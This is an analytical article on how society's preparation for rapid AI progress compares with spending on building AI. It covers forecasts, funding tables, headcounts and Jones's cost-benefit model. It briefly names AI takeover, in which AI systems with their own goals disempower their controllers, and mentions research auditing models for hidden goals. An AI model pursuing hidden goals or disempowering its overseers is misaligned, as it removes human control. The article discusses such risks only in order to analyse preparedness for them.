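# Why society prepares less for rapid AI progress than it spends on creating it

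## What it means to prepare for rapid AI progress

Preparedness for rapid AI progress is work that people do in advance so that institutions, laws, defences and ordinary citizens can cope if artificial intelligence (AI) improves very quickly. Rapid transformative AI progress is progress fast enough to compress decades of technological and social change into a few years. Many people who expect something like this also think that society does little to prepare for it, and far less than it does to create it. The work of creating it, called capability development, is research and investment meant to make AI systems able to do more. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models.

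The complaint that society prepares too little for rapid AI progress depends on a forecast of how large AI's effects will be. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the personal computer did has little reason to mind that few people are preparing for anything larger.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a fairly explicit version of the forecast, based on the growth of research effort. Human research effort, meaning the number of researchers and their productivity, grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort could grow much faster. The computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so developers could run roughly 25 times as many copies every year. This growth adds little to total research effort while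 AI systems cannot do a researcher's job. Once their combined work matches that of all human researchers, total research effort starts to grow at the AI rate.

Making a century of progress in ten years would take more than ten times as much research effort, because discoveries get harder to find as a field matures and because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. Using a standard growth model that includes both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over ten years.

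Ten million is so much more than 600 that the exact growth rates hardly matter. Two other assumptions do matter. AI systems must match human researchers on long, messy projects as well as on tests, and extra thinking must make up for much of the time that experiments, drug trials and laboratory building take. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow another factor of ten for these physical delays, but that factor is a guess. They think an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do much of AI research and so speed up further AI progress, is more likely than not this century and could begin within a decade. They concede that AI could instead turn out to be only as important as the internet.

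By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI research under human supervision. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models.

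Rapid AI progress is a worry partly because people and institutions would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy takes 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In their other version, events happen on their original dates, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

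### What there is to prepare for

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the name "grand challenges" to developments whose handling would greatly affect the value of present and future life. Their list runs roughly as follows:

- AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own disempower the people who are meant to control them
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones
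- concentration of power in one country, one company or even one person
- value lock-in, in which a group uses technology to make its views or its rule close to permanent
- digital minds, and what people would owe to AI systems whose welfare mattered morally
- space governance, including who may claim resources beyond Earth
- epistemic disruption, meaning damage to people's ability to reason together and agree on facts (AI could also improve it)
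- abundance, and whether the new wealth reaches most people

They add new competitive pressures, such as races in which the least careful country gets ahead, and a category for anything not yet foreseen.

Some of the preparation is quite ordinary. Governments could prepare for engineered pathogens by stockpiling advanced protective equipment, building systems to identify and track new diseases, and paying for far-UVC lamps, which emit a kind of ultraviolet light intended to kill airborne germs without harming people. They could guard against concentration of power by ensuring that data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain sit in several democratic countries. They could also sign a treaty banning missions beyond the Solar System without broad international consent. The chance to do so may come soon, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expected states to negotiate major new agreements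 on space by about 2027. The previous important agreement had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

AI safety research is a separate part of preparedness. It aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent them from causing severe harm, and it largely addresses the danger of AI takeover. Even if it succeeded, most of the problems on the list would remain, and one could get worse. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. An army of machines that reliably did what its commander intended would remove that check, and much safety research aims at something close to this kind of reliability.

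The wider meaning has a drawback, which is that it has no obvious boundary. It takes in much of the preparation that a count of safety researchers would miss, but if it includes every disease laboratory and every civil servant on an AI training course, it covers a large part of government.

### Who says society is unprepared

In May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by 25 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They called society's response "incommensurate with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress" and cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

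One of those numbers is a share of papers and the other is a share of money, so the gap between them is only a rough sign of how much was missing. Bengio and colleagues justified the one-third figure by the size of the stakes, not by a calculation. The figure also applies only to research budgets, so a company could meet the request and still spend far more on data centres than on safety.

Much of the dispute over timing is about another claim in the same paper. Bengio and colleagues wrote that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and people who would rather wait disagree. To limit the harm from a false alarm, Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach stated levels of ability and relax if progress slows.

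They also gave governments credit for first steps, and some of those steps have continued. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, world leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio chairs that assessment, whose second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the United Nations has set up its own scientific panel. An assessment is modest preparation, because somebody still has to act on it, but it does rule out the strongest version of the complaint, that nobody is doing anything.

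In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that even people who take an intelligence explosion seriously have concentrated on a few dangers, chiefly AI takeover and engineered pathogens, and that the other challenges look "alarmingly neglected". They accept that some problems can wait for better AI. They treat preparation for the rest like home insurance, because much of it costs little if the explosion never comes, and by the time people are certain that it is coming, they will have no time left to prepare.

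In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. Pringle's *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (2026) quotes Gates as writing, "Unfortunately, right now we are not preparing for it." Three weeks later, Gates told Reuters that no government was ready. The Straits Times' *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Governments are way behind on this one."

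Gates had sounded more hopeful in January, according to AsiaOne's *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026). His warning deserves some weight because he is a lifelong technology optimist who changed position within a year, but it is still one well-connected person's judgement, not backed by any count of money or people. TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026) predicted strong resistance from Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, where many attribute such warnings to a "doomer" attitude. A global slowdown would give the world more time, and Gates would probably support a credible plan for one, but he does not think it will happen, according to Axios's *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

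All these people agree that society is unprepared, but they have different gaps in mind. Bengio and colleagues want technical safety research and regulators with real powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse would add space law and the rights of digital minds. Pringle lists the three main risks in Gates's essay: job losses, criminals (including bioterrorists) with far better tools, and children who grow up with AI companions instead of friends. A government that spent heavily on retraining workers could address much of what worries Gates while doing almost nothing that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

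How much spending counts as preparation depends on the definition. The Straits Times reported that the Gates Foundation intends to spend at least $1 billion over two years on access to AI in health care, education and farming. That money counts if preparation includes sharing the abundance AI creates, but none of it is for safety research.

### Three senses of neglect

"Neglected" is as ambiguous as "prepared". It can mean that a field has few resources in absolute terms, such as a dozen people worldwide, or few compared with capability development. It can also mean that a field has fewer resources than the benefits would justify, so that another dollar or researcher would do more good there than in its present use.

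Spending less on preparation than on creation is different from spending less on preparation than the benefits justify. Suppose a river town spends $100 million a year on new houses and $1 million on flood defences. If that $1 million keeps the banks in good repair, and a second million would prevent only $100,000 of damage, the town is already spending enough on defences. Now suppose a town on a stormy coast spends $100 million on houses and $50 million on sea walls. If another $10 million would prevent $40 million of damage, the town is still spending too little on sea walls.

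The one-third that Bengio and colleagues asked for compares preparation with capability development. MacAskill and Moorhouse are describing the absolute size of the effort when they write that almost nobody has tried to think through legal protections for digital minds. They also write that AI takeover gets more and more attention but is "still much more neglected than it should be", which is a judgement about the benefits of giving it more attention.

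Each claim needs its own evidence. A careful count of people and money can show whether a field is small. Comparing it with capability development requires a second count and can mislead, because a boom in data-centre construction would make preparedness look more neglected even if nobody had stopped working on it. (The boom might also increase the need for preparation, but is unlikely to do so in exact proportion.) Decisions should rest on the judgement about benefits, which is the hardest to support because it requires estimating how likely and how bad the harms are, and how much the extra work would reduce them.

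### Why a society might prepare too little

Economists have two standard reasons to expect too little of this sort of work, and both are simple.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A company that releases a powerful model collects the revenue, but if criminals use the model to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. A company that looks only at its own accounts will therefore spend less on prevention than society as a whole would want. Bengio and colleagues warn of companies, armies and governments "reaping the rewards of AI development while leaving society to deal with the consequences".

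A public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A network that detects new pathogens early, for example, protects even the countries that did not help finance it. Each country therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and the network ends up smaller than all of them would like. Externalities mostly affect developers' decisions, while the public-good problem affects anyone who might pay for preparation, including philanthropists and national governments.

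Neither reason proves that society prepares too little. Companies lose customers and face lawsuits when their products do harm, and governments exist partly to pay for public goods. How well these corrections work for AI is an open question, with several competing explanations.

If developers' incentives are the main problem, we would expect companies to do more about safety where laws or customers make them bear the cost of harm, and to fail to keep promises when a rival pulls ahead. If the problem is instead how funders support research institutes, we would expect to find good projects without money, or money that the field cannot spend well because it lacks people, organisations and grantmakers, a limit known as absorptive capacity. A third possibility is that AI gets less attention than other issues, so people tell pollsters they are worried about it but rank it below prices and health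 care. Politicians may gain little from preventing a disaster that voters never see. Governments would then act mainly after a warning event, a visible incident short of catastrophe that makes a risk harder to ignore. Finally, people may not quite believe their own timelines, their forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. In that case, the budgets, careers and draft laws of those who expect drastic change within five years would look much like everyone else's.

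The gap may also need less explanation than critics think. Preparation could be small because early work would go to waste, because later AI tools will do the same work more cheaply, or because decision-makers have considered the prospect of a century of progress in a decade and found it unlikely. It could also be small now but growing about as fast as the evidence for rapid progress.

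## Counts of money and people

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to company guidance tallied in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). This is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. The main charitable funders of AI safety and related work expect to give away about $1.85 billion in the same year. The first sum is nearly 400 times the second.

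The arithmetic is right, but much of the larger sum does not go to capability development, and the smaller sum leaves out a good deal of spending on preparation. The ratio can be between about 10 to 1 and 650 to 1, depending on what each sum includes.

### Data centres, chips and research budgets

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion of the total, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Some of Amazon's spending has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, its cloud-computing arm, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent, or about 65%. (Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73%, which does not match those two figures.) Most of the rest went to Amazon's other businesses, such as retail. If the split is similar over the whole year, about $77 billion of the four-company total should be excluded from the comparison.

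AWS also rents out ordinary storage, databases and computing, and Amazon told investors it is adding capacity for this "core" business as well as for AI. Google's spending is a closer measure of AI spending, since the company said the vast majority went into technical infrastructure to support its AI investments.

The largest item that is hard to classify is probably the computing power that companies use to run finished models for customers. It doesn't train the next model, but customers' payments help fund the next training run, and a company can often move chips from one job to the other. An estimate of what society spends on making AI more capable should leave out most of this computing power, while an estimate of what it spends on bringing powerful AI into the world should include it.

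Capital expenditure also buys equipment and buildings that last for years. About 65% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. A grant typically pays a few people's salaries for a year or two. Comparing one year's chip purchases with one year's grants therefore exaggerates the difference in what each side has to work with that year, at least while purchases are growing quickly.

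The figure is also too low because it excludes researchers' pay and the data centres that other companies build in the United States, China and elsewhere. Adding everything that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing would count some spending twice, because they rent much of that computing from the same four companies.

A developer's research budget is closer to the definition of capability development. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to the magazine R&D World. That equaled about 60% of its revenue, which was $16.286 billion over the same six months according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At the same pace of spending, a full year of research and development would cost $19.5 billion. This figure covers only one company and presumably includes its safety research.

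### Who pays for preparation

The fullest list of charitable money comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a platform for public grant proposals and updates the list regularly. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest funder, formerly Open Philanthropy | 409 | 1,000 |
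| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds paid for by Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Dustin Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 |
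| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Platform for public proposals | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small early-stage grants | 1.2 | 4 |
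| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. But removing the four rows most likely to repeat other funders' money (Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) would lower the 2026 total by less than 4%.

The estimates are a bigger worry. Three funders account for $1.45 billion of the $1.85 billion, and all three figures are soft:

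- Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is what it is allocating to catastrophic risks of every kind. By mid-October its public database showed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Three large commitments missing from the database bring this to about $527 million, although one of them covers two years.
- The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and by November it had not published a list of them.
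- Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. It now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. In the summer, the same table had Longview at $350 million.

A cautious estimate of the total is about $1.1 billion. It counts $527 million for Coefficient Giving and $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, and assumes that Longview gives no more than it did in 2025. The estimate is probably too low, because two months of the year remained and Coefficient Giving publishes many grants late. Funders can also exceed their own estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million.

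Recorded figures can change even for past years. In the second half of September, the recorded total for one Coefficient Giving fund's 2025 grants fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because the organisation had changed the dates or categories of some grants. A $12 million error makes no difference to a ratio in the hundreds, but it is larger than the whole annual budget of several funders in the table.

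### What the funders' table leaves out

The table's most important omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. If Anthropic devoted 5% of its research budget to safety, to take an illustrative figure, it would spend nearly $1 billion a year, over half as much as all the funders in the table together. A small change in that percentage would matter more than anything most of the listed funders could do.

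The companies give much less to outside researchers through their joint fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded. Manifund reports that the fund now appears to be winding down. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

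The 2026 total also leaves out government institutes. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had roughly 75 people working on AI safety, the EU AI Office about 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation about 10. Even if the three together cost $200 million a year, which is surely generous at about $1.5 million for each of those people, they would raise the total by only 11%. The UK institute also draws on private money. Backers of its Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two funders from the table.

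Governments spend far more on using AI. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza found that US federal agencies committed $7.2 billion through AI contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. They searched for contracts whose descriptions mentioned artificial intelligence. The Defense Department accounted for almost 99% of the contracts' potential value. Some of these contracts may help the country withstand AI-enabled attacks, but the descriptions mostly concern buying and using AI, so counting them all as preparation would be misleading.

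A wide definition of preparedness would add the $500 million a year that the Gates Foundation plans to spend on access to AI, which is more than any funder in the table spends except Coefficient Giving. Vaccine research, disease surveillance and ordinary cybersecurity would add much more, although governments would pay for most of that work even if nobody expected rapid AI progress.

Manifund does not divide the money by problem, but work on less familiar problems, such as digital minds, space governance and value lock-in, is clearly a small part of the total. One indication is the amount sought by Forethought, the research institute where MacAskill and Moorhouse work. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked donors for $3.9 million to fund an expanded programme until June 2027, or $2.4 million for the basic one. The larger request equals about 0.2% of what funders expect to give in 2026 alone.

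Other organisations also work on these problems. Macroscopic funds research on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them, and the GTR fund lists concentration of power among its interests. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers the effects of AI on young people and defences against biological and cyber attacks. The share that goes to problems beyond AI safety is therefore well above 0.2%, and biosecurity probably accounts for a good part of it.

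### How far the ratio depends on the definition

The table below combines these figures in five ways. The third and fourth rows assume that a quarter of capital expenditure goes to capability development in the strict sense. That share is a guess, used only to show how much the answer changes under a different assumption.

| Spending on creating AI | Spending on preparation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
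| All capital expenditure of the four companies, $730 billion | Cautious total for grants, $1.1 billion | 650 to 1 |
| All capital expenditure, $730 billion | Funders' expected grants, $1.85 billion | 390 to 1 |
| A quarter of capital expenditure, $183 billion | Funders' expected grants, $1.85 billion | 100 to 1 |
| A quarter of capital expenditure, $183 billion | Grants, plus $1 billion for companies' own safety research, $200 million for public institutes and $500 million from the Gates Foundation, $3.55 billion | 50 to 1 |
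| Anthropic's research and development at the rate of early 2026, $19.5 billion | Funders' expected grants, $1.85 billion | 10.5 to 1 |

The highest ratio is about 60 times the lowest, and every choice behind them is defensible. Society still clearly spends more on creating AI than on preparing for it. The last row compares one company's research budget with the combined spending of all the large charitable funders Manifund could find worldwide, and the company spends ten times as much. Spending on preparation would be larger only if preparation were defined broadly enough to include a sizeable part of ordinary government.

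Preparation receives much less money and has far fewer people than capability development. It may still be enough, and these counts can't settle whether it is, because the two kinds of work need different amounts of resources. Training a frontier model requires enormous numbers of expensive chips, while drafting a treaty on space resources requires a few lawyers and some travel.

Counts are better for testing claims about absolute size. AI safety has grown beyond the few small charities that people who have followed the field for a long time may still picture. Trace, Manifund's separate database of AI safety funding, records about $3.5 billion in grants, with dated entries going back to 2007. If funders meet their plans, they will give more than half that amount in 2026 alone. The four technology companies spent $3.5 billion every day and a half in the third quarter.

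### People

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The 2025 figure comes from adding up the staff of known organisations in September, counting part-time work as fractions of a job. About 600 of them did technical research at 68 active organisations, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy at 45 organisations.

The compiler searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. This method can undercount or overcount. The list omits academics who study AI safety outside groups with that label, as well as several Chinese institutes. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, though one of the group's researchers would say 18. But it counts 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where perhaps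 a quarter of the work concerns transformative AI.

The growth since 2022 is less certain than the total. The number of people in governance and advocacy appears to have risen from 100 to almost 500, but nearly 300 of them work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Either these organisations roughly tripled in size within three years, or the earlier count missed many of their staff. Both are probably partly true. The number of technical research staff has grown more steadily, by about 21% a year since 2010.

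The list was made to count work on AI safety, so it is of little use for judging the wider kinds of preparation. It includes eight people at Forethought and two at Formation Research, which studies lock-in. Researchers at larger institutes spend part of their time on similar questions, but nobody has counted that time separately.

A second count covers only the companies. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the underlying count a rough estimate. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on the news-digest site Mentat, gives the numbers second-hand. It lists about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200, and xAI reportedly had two or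 three.

The two counts differ widely where they overlap. The 2025 list gives OpenAI about 25 people in technical safety and governance combined, while Olson's count gives it eight times as many. Six months of hiring can hardly explain the difference. More likely, Olson included jobs that the list left out, such as testing models before release or policing misuse, but neither count has a published definition that would confirm this. Replacing the list's figures for the companies with Olson's number would raise the worldwide total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

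The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, and most employees of an AI company do not make models more capable. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the companies' open positions in early March in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, compared with only 12% and 7% for research. If a tenth of the 11,000 employees were researchers, there would be about a third as many safety staff (373) as researchers (1,100).

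A third is certainly too high for safety's share of research. Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow, and a company that already has its researchers may be hiring mostly salespeople. Google DeepMind leaves selling to the rest of Google, so researchers must make up more of its staff. Many engineers who aren't called researchers also help build better models, and some of the 373 may not do research. The true share is between 3% and a third, but people quote the lower figure as if it were the only estimate.

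### Publications

Research output is a third way to measure the balance, and currently the weakest. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classified each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share had changed over time.

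Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggests that its product teams may simply have started to publish more.

The downward trend may also reflect little more than a change in where Anthropic publishes. Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which the count did not cover. Work on auditing models for hidden goals and measuring their honesty appeared there and not on the main research page.

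Secrecy causes the opposite error, making safety's share of publications overstate its share of the research effort. Companies seldom publish the research that most improves their best models, because competitors would use it, but they have good reasons to publish safety work. Google DeepMind further complicates the count by also publishing a lot of science not directly connected with its main language models. Finke counts a blog post and a research paper equally, and calls this the biggest fault of the analysis.

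The 1–3% estimate that Bengio and colleagues cited covers the whole field, so it avoids the problem of company blogs. But it counts a minor conference paper the same as a major result, and it cannot include capability research that companies keep private.

### Growth and the remaining gap

By Manifund's figures, grants will more than triple from $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. The four companies' capital expenditure was 84% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If it grew by that much over the whole year, the companies spent about $400 billion in 2025, or 700 times as much as the funders gave. On these numbers, the ratio has nearly halved to 390 to 1, but the gap in dollars has grown by about $330 billion.

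A critic and a defender of current efforts can therefore both cite the same year as evidence. The trend supports the defender if the expected grants arrive. Using the cautious total of $1.1 billion, grants have only about doubled, barely outpacing capital expenditure, and the ratio of capital expenditure to grants has fallen from 700 to 650. Whether preparation is catching up depends largely on what three funders do with money they had not publicly accounted for by November.

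Part of the tripling also comes from how Manifund built its table. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is a sum of published grants, while its 2026 figure is a planned total that also covers other catastrophic risks. A like-for-like comparison would show slower growth, though surely still fast compared with most charitable causes.

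Safety funding has grown faster than the number of people working on safety. Even if the safety workforce grew by 40% in 2026, about the average rate since 2022, expected grants per person would be more than twice what they were in 2025. This is one reason funders may struggle to spend the money well. The companies are hiring too. Shortly after Olson's column appeared, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its staff during 2026, so its safety teams would have to nearly double to keep their share.

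Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Funders would then have to give about $2.5 billion to keep the ratio at its 2026 level.

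## Calculations of how much spending would be justified

Governments often decide how much to spend on preventing deaths by putting a price on the lives saved and comparing it with the cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to the danger that AI kills everyone. He concluded that under most assumptions the United States should spend at least 1% of its gross domestic product on the problem every year, even if Americans cared only about themselves. That is about $310 billion, nearly 170 times what the main charitable funders of such work worldwide expect to give in 2026.

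### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

US agencies use about $10 million as the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger arrives within twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year, which Jones puts at about 5% of GDP.

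This simple version gives the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. It doesn't tell them what to spend if money can remove only part of it. Jones's full model therefore adds the effectiveness of spending, and assumes that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Spending anything at all is worthwhile only if

effectiveness (ξ) × period length (T) × willingness to pay (WTP) > 1.

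The three terms have exact meanings:

- ξ is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent one whole year's GDP on it. Jones assumes 0.5.
- T is the number of years until the danger arrives, during which the country can spend money on prevention. Jones assumes 10.
- WTP is what people would pay to get rid of the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's income. Jones starts with a life worth about 180 years of average consumption, then lowers this to 120 because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because of discounting. A 1% risk of losing 120 is 1.2. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, which leaves 0.6.

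The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The full equation puts the best level of spending at 15.8% of GDP a year. If spending is five times less effective, the product is 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the best level is zero. The first dollar does the most good, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each value at random from a range in which every number was equally likely.

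| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

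The 8.1% figure is an average of the best budgets for millions of imaginary countries, each calculated as if the country's risk and the effectiveness of its spending were known. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either.

### The cost of ten years' spending

The baseline result appears to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP comes to about $13,400 per person a year, or $134,000 over ten years. By the simple calculation, removing the 1% risk completely would be worth only $100,000, and this spending removes a third of the risk.

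The problem seems to come from T. Ten years of spending reduce the risk more than one year does, so T belongs in the benefits. But ten years also cost ten times as much, and the model compares the benefits with a single year's income. If costs cover the same ten years, T cancels out and the condition becomes ξ × WTP > 1. The baseline product is then 0.3, and the best level of spending is zero. This result can be checked against Jones's slides from August 2025, which state that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs about $85,000.

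The same correction would probably raise the share of simulations with zero spending from a third to more than 80%. But the corrected model still recommends spending about 8% of GDP a year if the existential risk is 5% and the other baseline values are unchanged. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of that risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The recommendation therefore ranges from nothing to trillions of dollars a year, depending on which informed estimate of the risk is used.

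Jones also offers a rougher estimate that holds up better. It assumes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, which is a guess. Multiplying this responsiveness (0.01) by the risk (1%) and the value of a life (180 years of consumption) gives 1.8%. This is better read as 1.8% of one year's consumption for the whole period than as a share of GDP to spend each year, which is how Jones treats it. It amounts to about $1,000 per person, or $34 billion a year for the United States over ten years. That is about a ninth of Jones's 1% of GDP, but 18 times what the main charitable funders expect to give worldwide in 2026.

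Jones's public statements have been less definite than the model's results. In the August slides, he calls $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Covid, asteroids and foreign aid

Jones supports the large numbers by comparing AI to Covid-19. The pandemic killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit the deaths. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

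If the 4% was roughly one year's loss, the same rate would justify giving up about 13% of a year's GDP to avoid a 1% risk, or 1.3% a year for ten years. That is close to Jones's minimum and far below the 15.8%. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think the country chose the right level of sacrifice. Much of the loss also came from people staying at home to protect themselves, whereas individuals have no way to protect themselves from extinction.

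A comparison with asteroid defense suggests that less spending is justified. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, estimated that US work on deflecting asteroids cost at most $3 billion and lowered the chance of losing the American population over a decade by about 12 in a million. That is about $750,000 for each expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. With the lower value, the product in Jones's original condition falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending falls to zero.

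Chevalier doesn't conclude that lives are worth so little. People may want protection but find it hard to judge whether their government is buying enough of it when the probabilities are tiny. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Using past spending to find the right amount is also circular, because it assumes that governments spent the right amount. This problem weakens the Covid comparison as much as the asteroid one.

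A follow-up to Jones's paper uses foreign aid to estimate how much people care about strangers. It divides income between consumption, aid that saves lives now, and AI safety. Countries already give up some consumption to save lives abroad, and preventing extinction would protect about eight billion people at once. Including even this modest altruism therefore raises the best level of spending on AI safety from 1.8% of GDP, for a purely selfish country, to 4%. The 4% is based on Jones's rougher estimate, so it should probably also be divided by ten, which would leave about $76 billion a year.

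Aid budgets are an unsteady measure of altruism. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion or 0.26% of their national income, according to *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid. Concern for strangers in those countries surely didn't fall by nearly a quarter in one year. The follow-up partly addresses this problem by concentrating on life-saving programmes that survived the cuts, but a government that cut its aid could fairly reply that its voters have shown they want to pay less.

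### What the next billion dollars would buy

If the best level of spending is $34 billion a year and each extra dollar does less good than the last, then $2 billion is too little. The weak point is the $34 billion estimate, because it depends on how well the spending works, which is only an assumption in the model. Jones ends his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence there is on this.

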